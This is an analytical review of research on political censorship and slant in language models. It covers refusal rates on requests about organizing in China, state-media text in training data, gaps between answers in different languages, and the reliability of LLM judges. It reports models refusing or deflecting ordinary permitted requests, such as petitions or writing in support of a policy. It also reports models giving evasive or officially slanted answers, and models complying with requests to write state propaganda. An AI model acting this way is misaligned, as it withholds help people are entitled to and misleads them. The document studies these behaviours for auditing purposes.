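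Liu and colleagues also checked whether organizing of any kind made the models refuse more often. They added 12 requests about events like book drives and blood donations, where organizing raised refusals by only 8 points. The extra effect for political organizing, about 19 points, is significant if topics are the unit of analysis (p = 0.037) but not if models are (p = 0.26). DeepSeek showed no organizing effect, perhaps because it already refused 90% of the requests about China, which left little room for an increase. The averages in the table also combine all three kinds of place, so they do not directly measure how the models treat organizing in China.

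These results only partly match those of King and colleagues, who found that censors mostly tolerated criticism. The Chinese models refused 42% of the requests in which users wanted to write something critical on their own. The wording may have triggered some of these refusals. The requests about strikes, for example, were for help with a "strike brief" even when the user wanted to work alone. But the models could mostly distinguish solitary requests from those involving mobilization. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95% of the solitary political requests as not involving mobilization. Doubao often refused even to classify requests about organizing in China.

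Pan and Xu describe an incentive to block too much, which could explain the extra refusals. The theory may also be incomplete. Researchers still disagree about what Chinese censors look for, and *Dilemma of Criticism* cites the argument that the party tends to ban news that threatens its legitimacy. Either explanation is consistent with a model that refuses requests about both organizing and criticism.

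### The same experiment in Chinese

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. The effect of organizing was almost the same, at about 29 points, but the effect of naming China fell from 62 points to between 18 and 20. Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused more often in Chinese than in English. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues measured the gap between places, not the overall refusal rate. A model may, for instance, treat anyone who writes in Chinese as being in China, and so refuse more requests about Lyon as well.

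The models also deflected more often in Chinese, meaning they avoided giving the requested help, or hedged it heavily, without openly declining. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting them as failures to help raises the effect of naming China from 18 to 32 points in the Chinese-language test but barely changes it in English.

It is not always obvious whether a reply counts as a refusal. When asked in English to help with a petition in a Canadian city, Kimi gave a practical plan. For Chinese cities, its reply cited citizens' right to express their opinions "in accordance with the law" and referred the user to official channels. Liu and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it only redirects the user, but not if it also gives part of the requested help. Another auditor might define refusal differently and get a different country effect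 from the same answers. Testing only in English would miss most of this problem, and counting only open refusals would underestimate how often the models withheld help in Chinese.

### American models and Chinese politics

The American models also refused more often when a request was about China, rejecting 22.9% of those requests and almost none of the others, including those about American cities such as Chicago and Boston. A higher refusal rate for requests about China is therefore not enough to show that the Chinese state has influenced a model's developer.

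Concern for the user is a plausible explanation for the American refusals. The requests are worded almost identically, but organizing a strike against government policy could lead to arrest in Guangzhou, while such strikes are ordinary in Lyon. The refusal rates also roughly follow the risk to the user. The published rates imply that the American models refused about two-thirds of the requests to organize opposition in China, a quarter of those to organize support, and only about 1% of those to write alone.

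This explanation fits the Chinese models' refusals less well. Those models refused nearly a quarter of the requests that asked only for help writing in support of a government policy, which should be safe almost anywhere. Their country effect was also 39 points larger than the American models'. If the American effect measures ordinary caution about China, the 39-point difference still needs another explanation. But caution may multiply refusal rates instead of adding to them, so the figure is only a rough guide.

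The Oversight Board tested more countries, asking ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the more restrictive countries (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and 14% of those about the freer places (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Some American models showed larger gaps than DeepSeek's. Llama 4 Maverick's refusal rate rose from 0% for the freer group to 30% for the restrictive one, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 16% to 59%, while the two DeepSeek models' rates rose from 4% to 30% and from 7% to 35%. The DeepSeek rates are less certain because the Board's separate table on Taiwan does not match these figures for the DeepSeek and Google models. Grok 4 Fast refused no requests about either group, so a developer can evidently avoid this pattern.

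Safety concerns do not explain all of the Board's results either. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four free places, although people in Taiwan can criticize their government without legal risk. The model may have learned to associate Taiwan with dangerous or contentious topics. Suzor, a member of the Board, writes in *An Export We Don’t Want* that many of the effects could come from inadequate checks by companies instead of deliberate censorship.

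A country's name can also change how plausible a request seems. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 800 pairs of scenarios about violations of international law, with the aggressor and victim swapped within each pair. An LLM judge scored how unevenly each model treated the two countries, from 0 to 15. Every model treated countries in conflict or political tension more unevenly than invented or uncontested ones. But rewording the opening sentence without swapping the countries also changed the answers considerably. Swapping the countries added only 1.24 points to that effect for countries in conflict or tension, and 0.57 for the others.

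The two Qwen models in this test rejected a scenario as false for one country but accepted it for the other in 22% and 14% of the pairs about countries in conflict or tension, compared with at most 3% for any other model. Their scores were also much more uneven when China was involved, by 1.6 and 2.4 points. MiniMax's model, which is also Chinese, showed much less of this effect, so not all Chinese models are especially sensitive to China. When Abboud and colleagues told the models to accept the hypothetical situation, the scores of all three Chinese models became more even. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that invented countries cannot fully separate political bias from the legal and historical associations of real names. The same limit applies to Liu and colleagues' requests about "lawful" protest in Chinese cities.

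The experiment therefore shows that political circumstances affect the Chinese models' refusals, but not who or what caused this. Liu and colleagues consider regulation, training data, and safety training against related harms that also made the models refuse requests about peaceful politics. They acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations. A model could learn from news reports and official statements that organizing in China leads to bans and arrests, without any instruction from its developer. American models could have learned this from the same text. In that case, subtracting the American models' 23 points would remove some of the Chinese state's influence along with ordinary caution.

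## State-controlled media in the training data of Western models

An audit misses any state influence that the target model shares with its baseline panel. American models usually make up most of the panel, and they may share some of that influence if they also learned about China from text that the Chinese state controls. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues present six studies suggesting that this has happened. They concede that each study alone has other, possibly harmless, explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

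### Official wording in a public training set

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the data they train their leading models on, so Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX as a public substitute. CulturaX is a cleaned collection of web pages, with about 189 million documents in Chinese, taken from Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use. The researchers looked for wording from about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, and from about 199,000 articles on Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

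A web page matched if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the threshold, and one judged that 86% involved copying, the other 95%. Among pages that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

Waight and colleagues note that the matching pages outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one. This comparison counts copies of official text anywhere on the web, but for Wikipedia it counts only the site's own pages. When they searched for copies of text from both sources, the ratio was 12 to one.

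Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so counting the pages of state outlets would miss most of this material. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted such pages in another public collection and found that state outlets supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The two results are compatible, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%.

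State outlets matter more in languages with little other text. They supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages that Li and colleagues examined. In English, they supplied only about 0.2% of pages in 2025, but the share of these pages that came from outlets under government editorial control had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93%. Much of the recent increase occurred because independent public broadcasters began to block web crawlers. The 93% does not come only from authoritarian states, because it includes the US government's foreign broadcasters, which the database behind the study reclassified in 2025.

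The CulturaX search shows that official wording is common in public training data about Chinese politics, but not how much of this text OpenAI or Anthropic kept or whether the text changed any model's answers. Some matching pages may quote official statements to criticize them.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

In the second study, Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had been trained on official text. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished the official articles from other Chinese web pages, and about as many that were typical of the other pages. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and checked whether it produced something close to the second half.

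Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary web phrases. The official phrases were also harder to predict from their wording, so the models are unlikely to have completed them by lucky guesses. The phrases probably appeared many times in the training data. But a model can complete a slogan without its answers favouring the party that coined it, and it may have learned the slogan from foreign newspapers that quoted it.

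### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether official text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model whose original training data included very little Chinese. They trained one copy on news articles that the government had scripted, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages that matched neither group. They then gave all the copies the same English-language training in following instructions.

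After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China than the original model almost 80% of the time when the researchers asked in Chinese. The figure would be about 50% if the training had changed nothing. It measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much, so a small but consistent shift could produce it. Some changes were large, however. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, as did a copy trained on 64,000 random web pages, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles the model answered that China was a democracy.

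This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training data, so only it directly demonstrates cause and effect. All three kinds of text made the model more favourable to the Chinese government, so exposure to Chinese text in general may explain part of the result. But scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news about similar events, which a difference in language or culture does not explain.

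It is less clear how far the result applies to commercial models. Llama was trained on the Chinese articles at the end of its training, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. Commercial models are also trained on a great deal of other material about China. The effect was strongest in Chinese and also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, both of which have writing systems that overlap with Chinese. It appeared in English too, so a baseline panel that answers in English may not be entirely free of this influence.

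### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from official Chinese text, they should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages and translated the answers. Nine research assistants then compared each pair in one language, without knowing which answer had been translated. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, which is close to chance, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive in Chinese.

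An LLM judge found the same pattern in four commercial models, choosing the Chinese-language answer about China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for the United Kingdom or the United States. Friendly coverage of the Russian and North Korean governments in Chinese state media might explain the results for those countries, but national pride would not.

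In the fifth study, Waight and colleagues used real people's questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taking 822 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. This shows that the difference occurs with the kinds of questions people ask, but adds little evidence about its cause. In a sample of political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese, half were for written material such as school essays or work documents, so its slant can also reach readers who never used it.

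An answer can be more favourable to a government without being false. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. A model may reject a false story and still describe a parliament or a president in official terms.

### Thirty-seven countries and their languages

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. This rule makes a country's media more likely to dominate the text in its language, but it excludes Russia and the whole Arab world. The researchers asked four models about each country in English and in its national language, then compared the results with the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index.

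The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured that country when answering in its own language rather than in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly less favourable. The pattern mostly persisted when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language. It did not generally appear when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the country where the language is spoken, so the models were not simply more positive in certain languages.

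The study does not establish that censorship causes the pattern, because countries with little press freedom also differ from Norway or Denmark in wealth, nationalism and the amount of text they put online. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that political answers vary with language around the world, but it did not trace particular narratives through the training data.

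### Culture or censorship?

Texts in different languages reflect different cultures as well as different levels of censorship. People may describe their own leaders more warmly in their own language without any pressure from the state, and a model's answers may vary with the likely reader. The results for countries with a free press are evidence against a general tendency of this kind, which would also make answers in Norwegian favour Norway. But political culture could differ between free and unfree countries in ways that affect how people write.

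Chinese allows a closer comparison because it has two scripts. People in mainland China mostly use Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) tested seven Western models with the same prompts in both scripts, so differences in grammar or translation could hardly affect the results. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, but in Traditional characters it described camps, surveillance and genocide.

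The prompts covered 1,147 sensitive subjects, 500 of them political prisoners, and 491 random nouns as controls. If answers differed between scripts only because of culture or the amount of training text, the differences should appear for the nouns too. Ahmed and colleagues compared refusals, how opinionated the answers were, how closely they resembled text from a censored encyclopedia, and how strongly the models associated the subjects with positive and negative words.

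They found some evidence of what they call censorship bias in every model, but the results are less consistent than this suggests. With prompts in Chinese, 17 of the 28 tests on sensitive subjects were statistically significant, compared with eight of the 28 on random nouns. The refusal test counted a difference in either direction as evidence of bias, and five of the seven models refused more often in Traditional characters, the opposite of what one might expect. Without the refusal tests, the counts are 11 of 21 for sensitive subjects and seven of 21 for nouns. There were also more than twice as many sensitive subjects as nouns, which made small differences easier to detect among the sensitive subjects.

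The comparison of simplified and traditional Chinese is therefore only modest evidence that censorship is the cause. It also cannot fully separate censorship from culture, since Taiwan and the mainland differ in both. The difference between scripted and unscripted news in the Llama experiment is better evidence, because both sets of articles came from the same country, language and media system.

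### Newer models and the DeepSeek result

On a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeated several of the studies with models that were new when the article appeared. For *Model Audit*, they put 828 questions to nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and had six LLM judges compare the answers. Every model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

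The original studies counted refusals as answers, and a refusal usually lost to a full answer in the other language. The replication instead dropped any question that a model refused in either language. This removed 23.8% of the questions for Gemini and 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the results for these two models cover only the questions they answered in both languages.

*Memorization Evidence* found that newer models also completed more of the official phrases. But these models were newly instructed to continue the text directly and were allowed longer replies, and the scoring program now searched the whole reply for a match. These changes make it hard to say how much memorization has increased. The repeat of the 37-country study, *Cross-National Audit*, again found more favourable local-language answers for countries with less press freedom.

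DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China were strongly favourable even in English. They described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan, and its legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". The judges chose its Chinese answer as more favourable than its English one only 59% of the time, but this does not show that Chinese state influence had little effect on the model.

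*Cross-Model Audit* reveals this by comparing different models in the same language. The nine models and two languages make 18 entries for each country. Each model was compared with two others, so that the pairs formed a ring, and two LLM judges chose the more favourable answer in each pair. The comparisons between a model's own Chinese and English answers link the two languages. A Bradley-Terry model, a method that also serves to rank chess players from their games, then finds the scores that best fit all the results:

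P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

Here s_i is the score of entry i, and an average entry scores zero. In both languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of giving the more favourable answer about China were about 40 times those of the average model, so under the formula it would give the more favourable answer in about 98% of comparisons with an average entry. The 59% for its own two languages corresponds to odds of about 1.4 to one.

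One of the two judges was DeepSeek V3.2, an earlier model from the same company, and the ring compares most pairs of models only indirectly. Neither weakness is likely to explain a difference this large. In the original study, an LLM judge also found DeepSeek R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts.

### What a language gap leaves out

The language gap is the difference between one model's answers to the same question in two languages, so anything that affects both answers equally cancels out. In this invented example, higher scores mean more favourable answers about China, and zero means no state influence.

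| Source of influence | American model, English | American model, Chinese | Chinese model, English | Chinese model, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese training text | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Steering in every language | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |

Both models have a language gap of 1.5, so the gap doesn't reveal the steering. Comparing the models in Chinese gives a difference of 4, which reveals the steering but misses the 1.5 that both models learned from Chinese text. An audit therefore needs both comparisons. Even together, they will underestimate the state's influence if the training text also affects the English answers, as it did in the Llama experiment.

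Real effects may not add up this neatly. A model that already gives very favourable answers in English has little room to become more favourable in Chinese, which may be why DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap was so small. But *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found a shift much like the one in the table. Models that process both images and text used official Chinese framing in 16% of their answers to Chinese prompts and 6% of their answers to English prompts, and the shift was nearly the same whatever country the model came from.

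Several other tests suggest that Chinese models' slant persists across languages. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, DeepSeek kept its pro-government positions on Chinese issues even when the researchers translated the prompts. All the Chinese models in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) failed a test on Taiwan's sovereignty, often with the same censorship in English and Chinese. Pan and Xu also found smaller differences between languages than between Chinese and American models. An auditor can avoid the problem by scoring each answer on a fixed scale, as Ozerov (2026) does for questions in several languages in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, but must then decide what counts as neutral.

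### Does the slant come from pretraining?

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that geopolitical bias comes mainly from post-training. They compared seven small open-weight models before and after post-training by asking them which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. Six of the seven were close to neutral before post-training. Afterwards, six of the seven had moved in the direction expected from their developer's country, with Western models becoming less favourable to China and most Chinese models becoming more favourable.

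Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, with its score for favouring China rising from −0.15 to +2.91, where zero is neutral and +3 means odds of about 20 to one. When the researchers asked in Chinese, the score was only +1.92. Measuring only the gap between languages would therefore have made Qwen seem biased against China in Chinese, when it strongly favoured China in both languages.

These results are good evidence of steering or some other influence during Qwen's post-training, but they do not refute Waight and colleagues. Before post-training, all seven models were slightly more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if Chinese text had influenced them. The shifts were small, between 0.06 and 0.81, and some may have arisen because the Chinese prompts imitated the style of Xinhua, the state news agency. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that their test may not reveal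 every bias a model has before post-training, and choosing sides in an invented border incident is quite different from describing the National People's Congress.

### Distortion without a developer's intent

If Claude describes the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese because its training data contains official text, the distortion comes from the state, but Anthropic did not introduce it deliberately. The Chinese government may not have intended it either. Its scripts were for newspaper readers, and Waight and colleagues believe the influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional.

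An answer is equally slanted whether or not the developer intended it, but the remedy depends on how the slant arose. A developer that included official text without noticing can look for more varied sources or reduce the weight of copied articles. Choosing official sources to satisfy a regulator would be deliberate steering, even though it also works through the training data. It is harder to classify a company that knows about the slant but leaves it alone because better data would be expensive. This seems closer to negligence than to steering, but an auditor who sees only the answers cannot tell which it is.

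States may also begin to write deliberately for models. Waight and colleagues point out that state outlets often offer their articles for free, while many independent publishers charge readers or try to keep AI companies from using their work. State media can also influence a model's answers after training. When Li and colleagues gave models state media articles to consult while answering questions about territorial disputes, the answers shifted toward the publishing country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English.

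Companies could close the language gap without removing the influence, for example by having their systems translate every question into English before answering. An auditor who measured only the gap would record an improvement, even if the English answers still repeated official claims.

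## Models that answer but slant the answer

An audit that only counts refusals will pass a model that answers every question with the government's version of events. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports that two recent Chinese models almost do this. Frank compared models' answers to 32 prompts about Chinese politics, covering eight topics at four levels of harshness. One mild prompt is "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", and one of the harsher ones calls Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator.

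### Tiananmen and Kent State

Every question about China has a Western parallel with the same structure. Frank paired the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, where National Guard soldiers killed four students.

These pairs are much less closely matched than Liu and colleagues' requests, which changed only the place. The events differ in scale, date and how much has been written about them. The governments' current positions also differ. The United States formally apologised for the internment in 1988, and a presidential commission condemned the Kent State shootings within months, so a model that repeated the official American position on either event would give much the same answer as a historian. China's government still defends its actions in Tiananmen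 and Xinjiang, and its official account differs greatly from a historian's.

The pairs can show that a model treats Chinese abuses more delicately than Western abuses that are no longer disputed, but they can't rule out a slant toward the American government. An auditor testing for that slant would need events on which the government still rejects its critics' account, such as a recent air strike with disputed civilian deaths.

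### From eight questions to 32

Frank put the questions to 46 models from 28 developers through OpenRouter, and 38 of them returned enough answers to use. A positive score means a model censored the China questions more often than the Western ones. Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B both scored +74 percentage points. Amazon's Nova scored +38, and a model from the Chinese company Meituan scored +21. Another four scored between +10 and +20, and 29 were within 10 points of zero, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. GLM-4.5-Air scored −10.

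Three of the eight models above 10 points come from outside China: Nova, Palmyra from the American company Writer, and Solar from South Korea's Upstage. Frank suggests that Nova's score may come from its training data but did not test this.

Frank does not define what counts as censorship in this screen. In Frank's other tests, Qwen3-8B refused 12.5% of the English questions and 25% of the Chinese ones. In a companion study, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), the model refused nine of 120 prompts about China. Refusals alone could hardly add up to +74, so the screen probably counted some slanted answers too.

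An earlier version of the screen used only eight pairs of questions, and several scores changed sharply when Frank expanded it to 32. The last column of the table gives the implied score on the 24 added pairs, assuming that the 32 include the original eight and that the answers to those stayed the same.

| Model | 8 questions | 32 questions | Implied score on the other 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | +88 | +9 | −17 |
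| DeepSeek V3-0324 | +75 | −3 | −29 |
| MiniMax | +61 | 0 | −20 |
| Ernie | −50 | +74 | +115 |

A single changed answer moves the score by 12.5 points when there are eight questions and by about 3 points when there are 32. Frank concludes that most of the early results were noise.

A confidence interval gives a better idea of how much noise to expect. Suppose that Kimi K2 censored none of the Western questions, so that its score is simply the share of China questions it censored, 7 out of 8. The usual formula, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve, gives a 95% interval from 65% to 110%, and no model can censor 110% of the questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed with simulated data that this formula usually makes the uncertainty of small tests look too small. For a simple percentage, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson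 interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 7 out of 8, the interval runs from 53% to 98%. For Kimi's later score of 3 out of 32, it runs from 3% to 24%.

The two intervals do not overlap, so the small number of questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The last column of the table supports this. For three of the models, the added questions would have had to reverse the result, and Ernie would have had to score above 100 on them, which is impossible. Something else must have changed between the two screens, at least for Ernie. Missing answers may be one cause, since Frank dropped eight models because of connection errors. OpenRouter may also have sent the questions to a different host.

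Even 32 questions is a small sample. Frank's summary counts Kimi's +9 as neutral, but the interval extends to 24%. It counts Meituan's +21 as strong, with an interval from about 11% to 39%. Answers to the four versions of a question on one topic are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that refuses one question about Tiananmen will often refuse the next. If answers within a topic had a correlation of 0.5, the 32 questions would carry as much information as about 13 independent ones, and Kimi's interval would widen to between 2% and 36%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for such clusters also fails with little data. To measure a rate of around 10% to within 5 points, an auditor needs about 140 independent questions, close to the 145 that Pan and Xu used.

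### Fewer refusals and more slant

Frank studied nine open-weight models in more detail, with 16 of the China questions in Chinese. Google's Gemini rated the slant of each answer that was not a refusal from 1 (neutral) to 5 (the official narrative). On the Western parallels, every model scored about 1.

| Model | Developer | Refused, of 16 | Slant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 0 | 5.00 |
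| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 4 | 4.83 |
| MiniCPM4.1 | OpenBMB | 0 | 4.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 1 | 4.33 |
| GLM-Z1 | Zhipu | 4 | 3.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 2 | 3.54 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 4 | 1.83 |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu | 3 | 1.08 |

An audit based on refusals would rank these models almost backwards. GLM-4, whose answers were nearly neutral when it gave them, would rank below MiniCPM4.1, which answered every question and mostly followed the official line. The two Qwen3.5 models would show no problem, although they received the maximum slant score on every answer that counted toward that score.

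According to Frank's abstract, refusals within the Qwen family fall to zero while slant rises to the maximum. In the published figures, the slant score rose with each generation, but refusals rose before they fell. Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) refused 6.2% of the questions, Qwen3-8B (April 2025) refused 25%, and the two Qwen3.5 models (February 2026) refused none.

These percentages represent one, four and zero questions out of 16. If Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B were equally likely to refuse, four differences between them would all go in the same direction one time in eight, so the drop from 25% to zero could easily be chance. Gemini also labelled two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, both short set phrases, as partly refusals, and counting those would raise its rate to 12.5%. The slant scores had little room to rise from 4.33. There is therefore only weak evidence that Alibaba replaced refusals with slanted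 answers, but much stronger evidence that the newest of these models slant nearly all their answers on these topics.

People also read 128 Chinese answers from four of the models. Half came from versions that Frank had changed internally in ways meant to have no effect, so each model's result still depends on only 16 questions. The readers found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, 78% of DeepSeek R1's, 9% of Phi-4's and none of GLM-4's. They rated 88% of GLM-4's answers accurate. The four models rank in the same order on propaganda by Gemini's scores.

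For Phi-4, however, the program recorded four refusals in 16 questions, while the readers recorded none and called 59% of the answers evasive. How restrictive a model looks can therefore depend on how a study distinguishes refusal from evasion, especially in Chinese, where Liu and colleagues found far more deflection.

### How well people and models recognise slant

A second person graded the same 128 answers. Frank reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

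κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If two people agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.5.

| Category | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.00 |
| Propaganda | 0.79 |
| Accurate | 0.68 |
| Wrong facts | 0.54 |
| Evasion | 0.40 |

People agreed completely on refusals and fairly well on propaganda, but poorly on evasion. This is an understandable reason to count refusals, even though counting them misses a lot.

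LLM judges also had trouble identifying evasion. Frank compared them with a person on 96 other answers, most of them from models altered in experiments. The person found evasion that suits the Chinese Communist Party in 16% of the answers, Claude Haiku in 32% and Gemini in 45%. The person considered most of the answers that only Gemini labeled evasive to be partly factual, accurate or merely empty. The judges agreed almost perfectly on answers about Tiananmen but often disagreed on those about Uyghurs.

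An auditor who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. Gemini flagged 43 answers. The person agreed on 14 of these and found 15 evasive answers in total, so Gemini caught 93% of the evasive answers and wrongly flagged 36% of the 81 others. If t and f are these two rates, then

corrected rate = (flagged rate − f) / (t − f)

This correction turns Gemini's 45% back into the person's 16%. If Gemini flagged 75% of another model's answers, the corrected rate would be 68%. The two models would then differ by 30 points before correction and 52 after, so a judge that overcounts evasion in every model's answers can make the models look more alike than they are.

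The correction works only if the judge makes the same errors on every model and topic, and the split over Uyghurs suggests that the judge does not. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a more elaborate way to build a judge's error rates into the estimate, and extends it to judges whose accuracy varies across the answers. The extension requires more human labels, because researchers have to measure the errors separately for each kind of answer.

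### When the judge shares the slant

A judge trained on the same one-sided text as the target may score the official account as neutral. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of political values on the left-right scale, tried to balance its judges by choosing one that leaned left, one that leaned right and one near the centre. On average, the three judges gave a left-leaning answer +50, a right-leaning answer −62 and an answer meant to be balanced +16, where a balanced answer should score zero. Their scores for the balanced answer were nearly the same, but this agreement doesn't show whether the answer was less balanced than intended or all three judges were off in the same direction.

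In other tests, judges agree much less. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had three open-weight judges score political answers from ten models on a five-point scale. Each pair of judges agreed on whether an answer was for, against or neutral in only 61% to 72% of cases.

Judges share errors, as the models in a baseline panel do, so adding more of them helps only a little. Three judges that all learned the same official account of Xinjiang, for example, would do little better than one. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for juries whose errors are correlated, and with a correlation of 0.5, the same vote is right only 82% of the time.

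Grading the same answers with judge models from different countries is a useful check. Abboud and colleagues had Claude and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 grade answers about international conflicts. GLM-4.7's scores were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher on a 15-point scale, but the two judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. As with Frank's slant scores, the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. GLM-4.7's scores also matched those of human graders less closely than Claude's did, so an auditor shouldn't simply average the two judges' scores.

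They also hid the names of the countries from Claude, and its scores barely changed. This is reassuring for disputes in which the names can be swapped, but the test would not work for Tiananmen, which any judge would recognise without the word "China". When Frank screened 20 models as judges, several refused to classify answers about sensitive Chinese topics, and one developer's models differed on this from one generation to the next. An auditor who drops the answers that a judge refuses to grade may lose the most sensitive ones first.

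A judge can also check answers against a list of facts instead of scoring their slant from 1 to 5, which leaves less room for opinion. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses 90 questions on 12 sensitive Chinese topics and over 1,500 facts that belong in the answers. For a question about how people in China remember Tiananmen, the facts include candles and the image of Tank Man. The judge decides whether an answer mentions, omits or contradicts each fact.

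Researchers collected ten answers to each question from two Qwen3 models. The models often stated falsehoods but sometimes gave the correct facts, which is good evidence that ignorance does not explain the false answers. The test can't measure how often Qwen3 distorts its answers in general, because the researchers chose the 100 of 960 questions with the least accurate answers and kept 90 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reference facts and Gemini checked them, so an American model's omissions could become part of the standard. However, anyone can inspect a list of facts and add what is missing.

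### Caution and censorship in InfoOps Bench

Refusals are also hard to interpret, even when everyone agrees on what counts as one. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts promoting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets. It requested each post in four ways, and an LLM judge counted a model as complying if its post kept the claim or made it worse. In July 2026, compliance across 17 models ranged from 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for the small model Ministral 14B.

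A low rate is desirable here, but it could mean that a model recognises propaganda, avoids politics altogether or protects a particular government. Quelle and colleagues therefore added two sets of 50 control claims. One set contains harmless claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. The other contains factually grounded criticism of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. The table gives compliance rates for some of the models. The drop is the difference in compliance between the two control sets, calculated before rounding.

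| Model | State-backed claims | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% | −14 |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% | 78 |
| GLM 5.2 | 76% | 99% | 92% | 7 |

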